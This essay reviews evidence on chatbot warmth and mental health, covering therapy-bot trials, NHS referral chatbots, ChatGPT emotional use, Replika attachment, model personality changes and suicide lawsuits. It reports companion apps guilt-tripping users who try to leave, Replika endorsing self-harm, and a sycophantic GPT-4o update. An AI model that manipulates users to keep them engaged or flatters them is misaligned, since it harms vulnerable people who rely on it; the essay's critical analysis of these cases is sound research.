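Other experiments on health coaching vary the method along with the tone. Li and colleagues describe one in which older French adults had a single session with a virtual coach. The less directive versions seemed more empathic and increased people's motivation and their confidence about overcoming obstacles, but they also gave people more say in the conversation. *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* compared motivational interviewing, which helps people find their own reasons to change, with confrontational counselling. Someone who responds better to motivational interviewing may prefer its questions, its kindness or both.

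### Therapy chatbots and symptom relief

The evidence that chatbots can relieve symptoms is better. A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.61 standard deviations but had small or non-significant effects on anxiety, stress and wellbeing. But nearly all of this research tests a complete product.

The best-known example is Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College fine-tuned on therapy dialogues that experts wrote for the purpose. Heinz and colleagues published a trial of it in 2025. According to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review in The Mental Elf, they recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted people daily for four weeks,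 and they could use it as they wished for another four.

The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-question scale that runs from 0 to 27.

| Average change in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | −3.50 |
| After eight weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | −3.71 |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51 per cent reduction in depression symptoms, but that figure covers only the Therabot group. People on the waiting list also improved, by more than half as much over eight weeks, as people who join a trial at a low point often do. The difference of three to four points between the groups is still worthwhile. Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more with Therabot, by about 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks.

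Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages and rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients in ordinary outpatient therapy rate theirs with a therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, told Dartmouth that he had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend".

The trial can't show whether friendliness helped Therabot's users recover, because it compared them with people on a waiting list. The difference between the groups includes the effect of everything else the users received. They got exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, daily prompts, and a place to write at any hour. Staff read the chatbot's messages after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. Participants also knew they were getting treatment, which can raise hopes and improve answers on a questionnaire. The trial's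 result would be the same whether a cold Therabot would have achieved 3.4 of the 3.5 points or only one.

The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from the Dartmouth centre where Jacobson works, calls for a comparison with an active alternative. A few studies include one. Im and Woo (2025), in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, reviewed 14 studies. In one trial, with 148 Chinese students, a therapy chatbot called XiaoE reduced depression more than either an e-book or a general chatbot, which suggests that having something to chat to was not enough. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT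 and with no chatbot in 185 adults. But therapy chatbots differ from general ones in content as well as manner, so these designs don't isolate warmth either.

The largest comparison with human treatment involved Kai, a chatbot that offers exercises from several kinds of therapy. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) describes the trial, in which 995 distressed university students in Israel spent 12 weeks using Kai, in group therapy or on a waiting list. Kai reduced anxiety more than group therapy did. Among students with clinical levels of anxiety at the start, 57.9 per cent of Kai's users no longer had them at the end, against 14.4 per cent in group therapy and 9.8 per cent on the waiting list, according to HCPLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes*. For depression, Kai was more effective than the waiting list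 but not more effective than group therapy.

Group therapy was a weak benchmark for anxiety, because it did not do significantly better than the waiting list. The lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. Students rated Kai about as warm and professional as the human therapists, so greater warmth probably doesn't explain its advantage. Shoshani credits Kai's constant availability, since anxiety often peaks when no therapist is there. Students who felt a stronger bond with Kai improved more, but improvement may also strengthen the bond, as with human therapists.

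A friendly chatbot does not always help. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports a trial of 76 people in London who were waiting for therapy, about two-thirds of whom were randomly assigned access to Wysa. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Thirty people dropped out of contact and individual results varied widely, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

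Friendliness also doesn't reliably keep people in a programme. Only seven of the 210 people in the Therabot trial withdrew, and 61 per cent of Kai's users were still active after 12 weeks. But in the studies that Im and Woo reviewed, about half of the people who used a version of Woebot for substance problems dropped out within eight weeks, while 74 per cent of new mothers completed six weeks with another version. After two weeks, 33 per cent of Wysa's everyday users were still using it. All these chatbots are supportive, so much of the variation must come from who the users are, what they need, and whether a research team is reminding them.

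### Referrals to NHS talking therapies

The most impressive figures on seeking help come from NHS Talking Therapies, a free service in England for people with anxiety or depression. People can refer themselves through a local website. Some of these sites have a pop-up chatbot, made by the company Limbic, that asks for the information the service needs and adds sympathetic replies. In 2024, Habicht and colleagues at Limbic published a study of the chatbot's effect in *Nature Medicine*.

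They compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar ones that kept an ordinary online form, looking at the three months before and after the change. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* gives these figures:

| Referrals | Services with the chatbot | Services with a form |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before | 30,690 | 30,425 |
| Three months after | 36,070 | 32,240 |
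| Change for everyone | +17.5% | +6.0% |
| Change for Asian and Asian British people | +39% | +8% |
| Change for Black and Black British people | +40% | +4% |
| Change for non-binary people | +179% | −5% |

The published overall increase of 15 per cent matches these counts only if the rise is divided by the later total. If referrals to the services with the chatbot had grown at the same rate as referrals to the others, there would have been about 3,500 fewer. Waiting times did not get significantly longer. The 179 per cent rise probably starts from a small number of people, but the increases among Asian and Black patients, who often have more trouble getting treatment, are large.

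Unlike most evidence on warmth, these figures measure what people did. But the services were not randomly assigned to use the chatbot, and one that adopts it may also be advertising itself or improving its website. More importantly, the chatbot differed from the form in many ways, such as appearing unprompted, adapting its questions to the person and being quicker to complete.

In comments from 42,332 patients, the positive themes were convenience, hope, realising that they needed treatment, and not having to deal with a human. Feeling cared for was not a theme of its own. People from gender minorities mentioned the absence of a human more often than other patients did, and Asian and Black patients were more likely than white patients to mention realising that they needed help. The comments averaged only 51 characters, so they give little evidence of why.

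Privacy alone can't explain why the chatbot did better than the ordinary form, because neither involved a human, as Sin (2024) points out in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*. A wish to avoid judgement may still be part of the explanation. In *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, some patients valued self-referral because it was more anonymous than going through a family doctor. Sin suggests that the chatbot seemed to be "alongside" people during a long list of painful questions, and that many might have given up without its caring prompts. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

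Habicht and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment comparing the AI chatbot, a form, and an interactive chatbot without AI. People rated the AI chatbot as the best to use. However, they were only imagining that they needed therapy, and a good rating doesn't show that the chatbot would lead to more referrals. A version with the same questions but no sympathy would have shown how much the sympathy added.

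Sin also asks what happened to the extra patients. A referral helps only if treatment follows, and the study did not report whether these people recovered.

### Stepping stone or substitute

Few experiments have varied a chatbot's empathic style and then measured whether people sought help from a professional or somebody they know, and this is the main gap in the evidence for warmth's benefits. One of the closest is *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot*, which randomly assigned 196 Belgian adults to a chatbot that expressed both empathy and respect for their right to choose, or to one that expressed neither. This design can't isolate the effect of empathy, and deciding whether to be vaccinated is quite different from telling somebody that you are not coping.

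Without direct tests, there are reasons to expect either result. Shame keeps many people from asking for help. Someone who tells a chatbot about panic attacks and gets a kind answer may find that talking about them is bearable, and that the problem has a name and a treatment. Having said it once, they may find it easier to tell a doctor. Warmth could also keep a person talking long enough for the chatbot to suggest seeing one.

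Chatbots seem to reach people who avoid mental health services. In *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, a survey of American adults, the wish to avoid being labelled mentally ill was the only significant positive predictor of chatbot use among distressed people. Earlier research links the same wish to avoiding care. According to the Maxwell School's *AI Is Changing How People Seek Mental Health Support*, cost and opening hours can't fully explain the appeal of chatbots, because the American crisis line 988 is free, always open and available by text. Many young adults still seem more comfortable with AI. These findings don't show how many chatbot users go on to professional care.

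Feeling heard by a chatbot may also meet the need that would have led a person to talk to someone else. If the chatbot eases their panic somewhat every night, they may keep putting off calling a doctor.

Two trials offer some support for this. Kai's users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. That might be harmless, since people who recover need less treatment. It would be worrying if the change occurred among students who were still ill, but Dolan's account does not separate them from those who had recovered.

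The other evidence comes from the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report how its 981 participants' preferences changed when they were asked whom they would rather talk to about personal issues:

| Daily conversations with ChatGPT | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | −10.3% | +11.6% |
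| Any topic | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal topics | Little change | Little change |

Shi and colleagues call this path dependence. A good experience with AI raises people's opinion of its support, so they choose it again and have fewer chances to find out what a friend would have said. The researchers randomly assigned the topics, so personal conversations probably caused the shift. But they did not randomly assign warmth, and the same conversations with a brisker ChatGPT might have changed preferences just as much or hardly at all. People's stated preferences may also differ from their behaviour, and the revised analysis of this trial found no significant effect of topic on how much people socialised.

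A chatbot's purpose may determine whether it leads people towards other help or away from it. Limbic's referral chatbot is for people who are already on a clinic's website, and its conversation ends with a referral. Kai offers treatment itself, so its users have less reason to look elsewhere. A chatbot can also be used alongside human care. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) studied 244 NHS patients in group therapy, some of whom used a Limbic chatbot between sessions. The chatbot users attended more sessions, dropped out less often and had a recovery rate 25 percentage points higher than the other patients. The study was observational, and more motivated patients may have been more willing to use the chatbot, but it gives no sign that the chatbot drew patients away from their therapists.

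Both effects could also operate in the same group of people. As an invented example, suppose 100 distressed people talk to a neutral assistant. Forty stay long enough for it to suggest seeing a doctor, and half of them (20) go. A warm assistant keeps 60 people that long. If 40 per cent of them go, 24 people see a doctor and warmth has helped. If only 30 per cent go, because the rest feel they have already had enough support, 18 people see a doctor and warmth has done slightly more harm than good. In both cases, the warm assistant would look better in a study that measured only how long people stayed.

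To measure how warmth affects help-seeking, researchers would have to randomly assign distressed people to warm and neutral versions of the same chatbot, with identical advice about where to get help, and check some weeks later who had contacted a doctor, a service or a friend. They would also need to know whether the people who contacted nobody had recovered or were still struggling. Trials that vary one feature of a chatbot are feasible. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a double-blind trial in which 160 adults used one of two versions of Woebot for two weeks, one with generative AI and one with scripted rules.

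## Companion apps and assistants in everyday use

Trials are poor at catching rare events. If a warm chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would have about a 90 per cent chance of including no cases. Trials also last weeks, while some people have talked to the same chatbot for years. Company logs, surveys of users and individual cases can fill these gaps. But the people they cover chose their own chatbots and how much to use them, so these sources are better evidence of how people use chatbots than of what warmth does to them.

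### Emotional use of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations. To protect privacy, a language model rather than people read them and answered up to 25 questions about each, such as whether the user was seeking comfort or whether the assistant had used a pet name like "sweetie".

The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day.

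The vast majority of conversations contained no emotional cues. Even among about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most people triggered a typical question in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations, a pattern that an average over all users would not show.

A survey of 4,076 users had similar results. Power users were slightly more likely than other voice users to call ChatGPT a friend and to find chatting with it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. Among the about 400 respondents with enough English conversations to analyse, those who considered ChatGPT a friend also showed it more affection and sought more support from it, so the automatic labels seem to measure something real. However, the survey was an optional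 pop-up, so people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more willing to answer.

In the same research, logs of everyday use could be misread as evidence that speech makes people emotional. Spoken conversations triggered most of the questions between three and ten times as often as typed ones. But when MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned people to voice or text in their month-long trial, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotion. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud. A warm assistant could attract emotional users in the same way.

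The researchers also tracked power users over time. Emotional use stayed level or fell for most of them and rose for a small group. People entered the study on a day of unusually heavy use, so some later decline was likely anyway. The logs can't show whether emotional use rose because ChatGPT drew people in or because something had gone wrong in their lives.

### Newer estimates of attachment

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.03 per cent of messages, show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company was looking for attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users in early 2025, according to Phang and colleagues, and 0.15 per cent of 400 million is 600,000 people.

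Estimates of anything this rare are fragile, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 1,000 users in a million are unhealthily attached, and a detector catches 800 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users. It would flag about 1,800 people, more than half of them by mistake, and the estimate would be 0.18 per cent instead of 0.10. A detector that missed more people than it wrongly flagged would make the estimate too low.

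Many young adults have tried chatbots for companionship, but such use seems to make up a small share of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude. In a survey of American and British people, nearly 80 per cent of 18- to 34-year-olds said they had some experience of using chatbots for companionship, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT conversations. It also cites Anthropic's analysis of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. About 6 per cent of those sought personal guidance, and 12 per cent of that guidance concerned relationships, or less than 1 per cent of all conversations.

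These figures are compatible because the survey counts people and the logs count conversations. Someone who has 99 conversations with ChatGPT about spreadsheets and one about a divorce is a "yes" in the survey, but only 1 per cent of their conversations count towards the figure from the logs. Trying a chatbot for company is also much more common than becoming attached to it. In the survey that Axios describes, people aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to report an emotional bond with an AI, but under 10 per cent of them did.

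OpenAI says that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 reduced unsuitable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80 per cent. In difficult conversations of this kind, clinicians found 42 per cent fewer unsuitable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's sample reply to a user who prefers AI to real people is still friendly. ChatGPT replies that it is glad the user enjoys talking to it, but that it wants to add to what other people give, not replace it. This shows that a warm reply can direct someone towards other people. But OpenAI measured only the replies, so its figures don't show whether users went on to see more of their friends.

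### How close people feel to companion apps

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI differ from general assistants because their makers design them for lasting relationships. Replika's users can name their companion, choose its appearance and, with a subscription, make it a partner or spouse. About half of them have a romantic relationship with their companion. The apps combine warmth with memory, role-play and round-the-clock availability, so researchers can't easily separate the effects of each.

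De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, asked 101 users to rate eight relationships, from a stranger to a close family member, on how far they could count on each one, how satisfied they were with it, and how close it felt. They rated Replika above a close friend and below a close family member on all three measures. By contrast, users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*.

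The researchers recruited these 101 people from Reddit communities devoted to Replika, which probably attract its most enthusiastic users. The participants also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as they did to apps and brands. Replika might have weakened their human relationships, or people whose friendships already meant little to them might be more likely to seek out Replika. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

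In a second survey, 120 Replika users imagined that various things they cared about had ceased to exist. The researchers asked about both disappointment and mourning, in case people were using "mourn" to mean mere annoyance.

| Imagined loss | Mourning (1 to 100) | Disappointment (1 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| Replika | 64.0 | 74.9 |
| Favourite brand | 46.6 | 63.8 |

Replika users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more. This suggests they felt something beyond attachment to a useful product. Still, these are predictions, and Replika's chief executive helped post the survey in the company's official communities.

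De Freitas argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that companions fit the standard psychological account of attachment. People want to stay close to them, feel distress at losing them, turn to them for comfort, and may draw enough security from them to cope better elsewhere. Companions can also seem to need care. HBS AI Institute describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users said they were leaving. Some chatbots made users feel guilty and some implied that users were not free to go, which is an extreme form of relationship-seeking behaviour.

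### Loneliness and suicidal thoughts

De Freitas does not regard attachment to an AI as harmful in itself. De Freitas and colleagues cite another of their studies, which found causal evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness, but its experiments lasted a week at most. It is unclear whether the relief lasts, because the 21-day trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games found no overall effect on loneliness.

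*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) looked for longer-term changes in Reddit posts. The researchers matched people who had begun to use Replika with similar people who had not, and compared how each group's language changed. Suppose, as an invented example, that the share of posts showing signs of loneliness rose from 4 to 7 per cent among Replika users and from 4 to 5 per cent in the comparison group. The estimated effect of Replika would be the difference between the two increases, 2 percentage points.

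Replika users began writing more about relationships and expressed more grief. Their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than comparison groups' posts. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes the study as one of the first causal, long-term examinations of how AI companions affect users.

That claim is too strong, because matching can only account for what people had already written. In interviews for the study, 18 users often said they had turned to an AI companion during a period of loneliness, grief or a relationship breakdown. Someone who downloads Replika the week after a breakup will probably write sadder posts for some months, with or without the app. The study is a good reason to worry about these users, but it doesn't establish that Replika made them worse.

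Evidence of a large benefit has similar problems. Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month (*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, 2024). Ninety per cent scored as lonely on a standard questionnaire. Thirty students (3 per cent) wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One of them thought it was "solely responsible" for this on at least one occasion.

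These statements deserve to be taken seriously, particularly because the survey did not prompt them. But nobody knows what the thirty students would have done without Replika. The survey also recruited current users, so it could not include anyone who had died and probably missed many who had found the app harmful and stopped using it. Even among respondents, 37 per cent reported no positive outcome.

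It is also uncertain how much Replika's warmth contributed. Users praised its constant availability and lack of judgement. Psychologists had written scripts for therapeutic conversations, and the app referred people to a crisis line when they used words associated with suicide. Any of these might have helped.

More students said that Replika had stimulated their relationships with people than said it had displaced them. The figures were 37 and 13 per cent among the thirty, and 23 and 8 per cent among everyone else. This counts against the idea that time with a companion always replaces time with friends. But most of the other students mentioned neither effect, and people may not notice that they have gradually neglected a friendship.

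Replika has also endorsed self-harm and suicide when users asked about them, according to an analysis of users' posts described in Scientific American. Many people in the same analysis praised the app for its support. The company later said it had fine-tuned its models to respond more safely. In a separate test of 29 chatbots, none gave an adequate response to a crisis, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*. Replika may well have helped some people and endangered others, but neither the survey nor the posts provide a rate that could be used to calculate its net effect.

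### When a company changes the personality

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the new version was too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode is a clear example of training on people's preferences producing unintended sycophancy. It doesn't show how much harm the update did, and it doesn't show that a warm tone was to blame, since the main complaint was about agreement and praise.

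GPT-4o remained popular after OpenAI went back to an earlier version of it. When GPT-5 replaced it as the default model in August 2025, many users were upset. They called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Protests resumed under the slogan #keep4o when the company announced that it would also end developers' access to the model in February 2026.

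*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes some of these users. One said they were "in full grief mode" and wished they had been able to say goodbye to their "best AI friend". In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, some users tried to recreate their old companion by writing instructions for the new model. These examples show that some people grieve and what they grieve for, but not how common this grief is.

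*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a more systematic study, in which De Freitas and colleagues compared this episode with an earlier one at Replika. In February 2023, after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about children, Replika abruptly stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play. A companion that had behaved as a lover now answered "let's change the subject". The researchers analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change.

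| Reddit posts | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Mentioned mental health, among posts expressing attachment-related loss | about 20% | about 15% |

The timing makes this better causal evidence than most observational research, and the February change almost certainly caused the reaction. Users did not choose when the company would change their chatbot, so breakups or bad months are unlikely to explain a sudden shift across a whole community. In their earlier preprint on Replika, De Freitas and colleagues also checked the same weeks of the previous year and a different Replika update, and found no similar rise in negative posts.

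However, the percentages describe posts, not users. The preprint's data contain about three times as many posts from after the Replika change as from before it, and upset people have more reason to post than people who haven't noticed anything. Reddit users may also be unusually devoted to the product. De Freitas acknowledges that a post using the word "depressed" is not a diagnosis.

The two changes also involved more than warmth. Replika removed a sexual feature that many people had paid for. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but it also had different abilities. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of comments in Japanese and English, cites a Japanese user who "cried all morning" over a lost bond and an English-speaking user who complained that the new model struggled with reasoning. Some users may also have missed GPT-4o's agreement more than its kindness. *Empathy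 Is Not What Changed* argues that the newer models had not become less empathic, and notes that no earlier published study had tested the users' claims.

These reactions reveal a vulnerability that a trial can't detect if the chatbot's personality stays the same throughout. People who become attached to a chatbot's personality depend on a company to preserve it, and the company may have good reasons to change it, such as making it less sycophantic. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that no platform has deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end. Replika's solution, about seven weeks after the change, was to let people who had joined before February restore their original companion.

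### Heavy use, dependence and addiction

Researchers disagree about whether the heaviest users are addicted. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study of Reddit discussions in which some people's chatbot use had become hard to control and was affecting their daily lives. The researchers think chatbot design is partly to blame, because a chatbot can satisfy almost any request immediately.

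In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question the idea of ChatGPT addiction because they see too little evidence that people suffer the harmful consequences or loss of ordinary functioning that an addiction involves. The 2026 review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* likewise found no proof of true attachment or a distinct addiction.

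The apparent conflict between that conclusion and De Freitas's account of attachment is partly a disagreement about the standard of proof. Replika users say they feel close to their companion, seek comfort from it and grieve when it changes, and De Freitas counts all of these as signs of attachment. A stricter researcher would want evidence that the bond works like human attachment over time, for example by helping people cope when the companion isn't there. Self-reports from a few hundred enthusiasts can't settle whether it does. Most of the 12 studies were also not designed to find a small number of severe cases, so the lack of proof doesn't mean that nobody is in trouble.

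Questionnaires can make dependence look common or rare. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 companion users in which 76 per cent had light to moderate dependence, far above OpenAI's 0.15 per cent. The survey included mild cases among people who had chosen a companion app, while OpenAI looked for serious signs among everyone who used ChatGPT in a week. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out that researchers have no official diagnosis to give them a common threshold. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes focusing on people who can't adapt when they lose one particular AI relationship, but presents this as an idea to test.

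In a Belgian survey, Bernaerts and colleagues questioned 349 people who had used chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, for mental health support. Participants rated their working alliance with the chatbot on six statements. Higher ratings correlated with more frequent use, at .26 among the 276 members of the public and .36 among the 73 students. A stronger alliance was also associated with longer conversations among students, but not among members of the public.

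The correlations are modest, and the researchers don't infer a causal direction. A bond might bring people back, frequent conversations might build a bond, or people who find the advice useful might both rate the alliance highly and use the chatbot more. The survey also suggests that warmth is only part of the appeal. Among members of the public, 70 per cent said they used chatbots because they were always available, compared with 52 per cent who said they felt well supported.

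Most of the survey's participants were in therapy or had been in the past, so the chatbot often added to professional help rather than replacing it. But of the 111 members of the public who were in therapy, 71 had not told their therapist about the chatbot. A therapist who doesn't know about these conversations can't correct bad advice or notice that a client has started to rely on the chatbot. Because the researchers recruited people who already used chatbots for this kind of help, the survey can't show how many other people chatbots have kept from seeking therapy.

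### Deaths and lawsuits

The most serious allegations about chatbots come from families of young people who died by suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in October 2024, a mother alleged that her 14-year-old son had become dependent on a Character.AI chatbot that played a romantic partner, and that the product's design contributed to his death. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

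Both boys died, and both had long conversations with a chatbot, but whether the chatbots caused their deaths is disputed. In May 2025, the judge in the Florida case allowed most of the claims to proceed because they could succeed if proved, without deciding whether they were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which leaves the question of cause unanswered.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the company's systems had sometimes failed to behave as intended in sensitive situations, and lists safeguards in long conversations among the things the company needed to improve. This matters for warmth because the people most attached to a chatbot are likely to have the longest conversations with it. But a general admission that safeguards sometimes fail doesn't show what happened in a particular case.

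These cases are valuable because transcripts can show exactly what a chatbot wrote, and a reply that encourages suicide is a serious failure whether or not it changed what the person did. It is harder to establish the chatbot's effect, because transcripts can't show what would have happened without it. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With so many people at risk using ChatGPT, some would die by suicide even if it had no effect on anyone, so the number of suicides among users can't by itself show whether it raises or lowers the risk.

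The lawsuits also combine several possible causes. A chatbot might have sounded loving, agreed with a dangerous belief, played a character, been available all night and failed to bring in a human. A family may reasonably object to all of these, but a developer who wants to prevent another death needs to know which ones mattered. Making the tone colder would do little good if the main problem was agreement or a failed safeguard, and it might discourage someone from mentioning suicidal thoughts.

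Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are reading court documents from these cases to trace how ordinary conversations turned into unhealthy attachments, and they hope to find a point at which someone could step in (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). They are especially interested in general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people may start using for work and then turn to for emotional support within days. They had not reported results by November 2026.

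Court documents contain only cases that ended badly, so a pattern that appears in nearly all of them may still be a poor warning sign. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million users come to serious harm, and that 90 of the 100 had called the chatbot their friend. If 30 per cent of the other users had done the same, about 3 million people would show the warning sign, and only about one in 33,000 of them would come to serious harm. To find better signs, researchers would need similar conversations from unharmed users, but companies hold those conversations and rarely share them.

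The Carnegie Mellon team also plans to have AI systems play users with different characteristics in long conversations with chatbots. This would let researchers change one chatbot behaviour at a time, such as how affectionate it is, without putting anyone in danger. The method's value will depend on whether the simulated users become attached and run into problems as real people do.

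## What balance developers should aim for

Any assistant will have some manner, so developers have to choose one before the evidence is complete. They have at least six plausible targets and can combine several of them.

### Six possible targets

A plain, tool-like assistant would answer the question without offering sympathy. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold mostly kept or improved their accuracy. A plain assistant also gives people less reason to become attached to it or volunteer private details. But some people who need help may give up after a curt answer, and plainness doesn't prevent sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on imagined quarrels, approval misled people about as much in a neutral tone as in a friendly one.

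An assistant that is moderately warm in every conversation would reach people who hide their distress. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller might come from a nurse, a worried parent or someone thinking of suicide, and the assistant can be kind to all three without knowing which one is asking. However, moderate warmth isn't necessarily safe. In the month-long trial of steering vectors, attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking. The trial didn't test kindness separately from claims of friendship, so moderate kindness without those claims might be less risky.

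A developer could instead fit the tone to the task. Shi and colleagues found that models trained this way were more honest under pressure than models trained to be uniformly warm. This approach suits someone who wants a spreadsheet formula at one time and comfort at another. It is harder to apply when one message contains several tasks. The man who wants to stop his antidepressants is asking about a medicine, stating a false belief and saying that he is miserable. Under Shi's categories, the reply would have to be professional, firm and warm all at once.

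An assistant that is warm in manner but firm in content avoids that problem, because it can be sympathetic about how he feels and clear about the tablets. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* advises assistants to disagree as follows: "State your view, give your reason, and move on." Combining warmth with firmness fits the evidence best, because agreement has affected people's judgement much more than tone has.

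This balance may be hard to achieve. Shi and colleagues tried eight system prompts, including one with explicit safeguards against sycophancy. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave sycophantic answers 89 per cent of the time and Llama-8B 77 per cent, on a test mostly about matters of opinion. Firmness also makes things worse when the assistant is mistaken.

The main argument for letting people choose an assistant's personality is that they like different things. ChatGPT offers presets such as Professional, Friendly and Efficient, as well as a warmth setting. In Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), OpenAI's Fidji Simo says the company wants ChatGPT "to feel like yours". The article also warns that a tailored tone can create false intimacy or reinforce what someone already believes. The people most at risk may choose the riskiest setting, just as the adolescents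 with worse relationships preferred a chatbot that claimed to care. Developers still have to choose a default for people who never change the settings.

An assistant can also use its warmth to encourage people to turn to others, which addresses the worry that a comforting chatbot will replace a friend or a doctor. But a suggestion to call somebody can feel dismissive, particularly to a person who has nobody to call. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) warn against training a model to recommend professional help every time emotions come up. Such training might teach the model that it is something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". No trial has established that these suggestions lead people to see more of their friends.

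The most promising default combines several of these targets. The assistant would be kind but firm about facts, less effusive when a task requires precision, and ready to mention other people when they could help. Adults could adjust the tone. No long trial has compared this combination with the alternatives.

### Training for kindness and accuracy together

Some targets are easy to try. A system prompt can make an assistant plainer, and a menu of personalities may need little more than several prompts. Developers should still ask each personality the same questions to check that they all give the same facts.

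To teach a model to fit its tone to the task, developers need training examples from many subjects, including messages that mix them. To teach it to be warm but firm, they need examples of kind disagreement, which they could collect from skilled therapists, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggested, or have experts write. They should also include examples of kind replies that agree with sad users who are right. Otherwise, the model might learn to contradict everyone who sounds unhappy.

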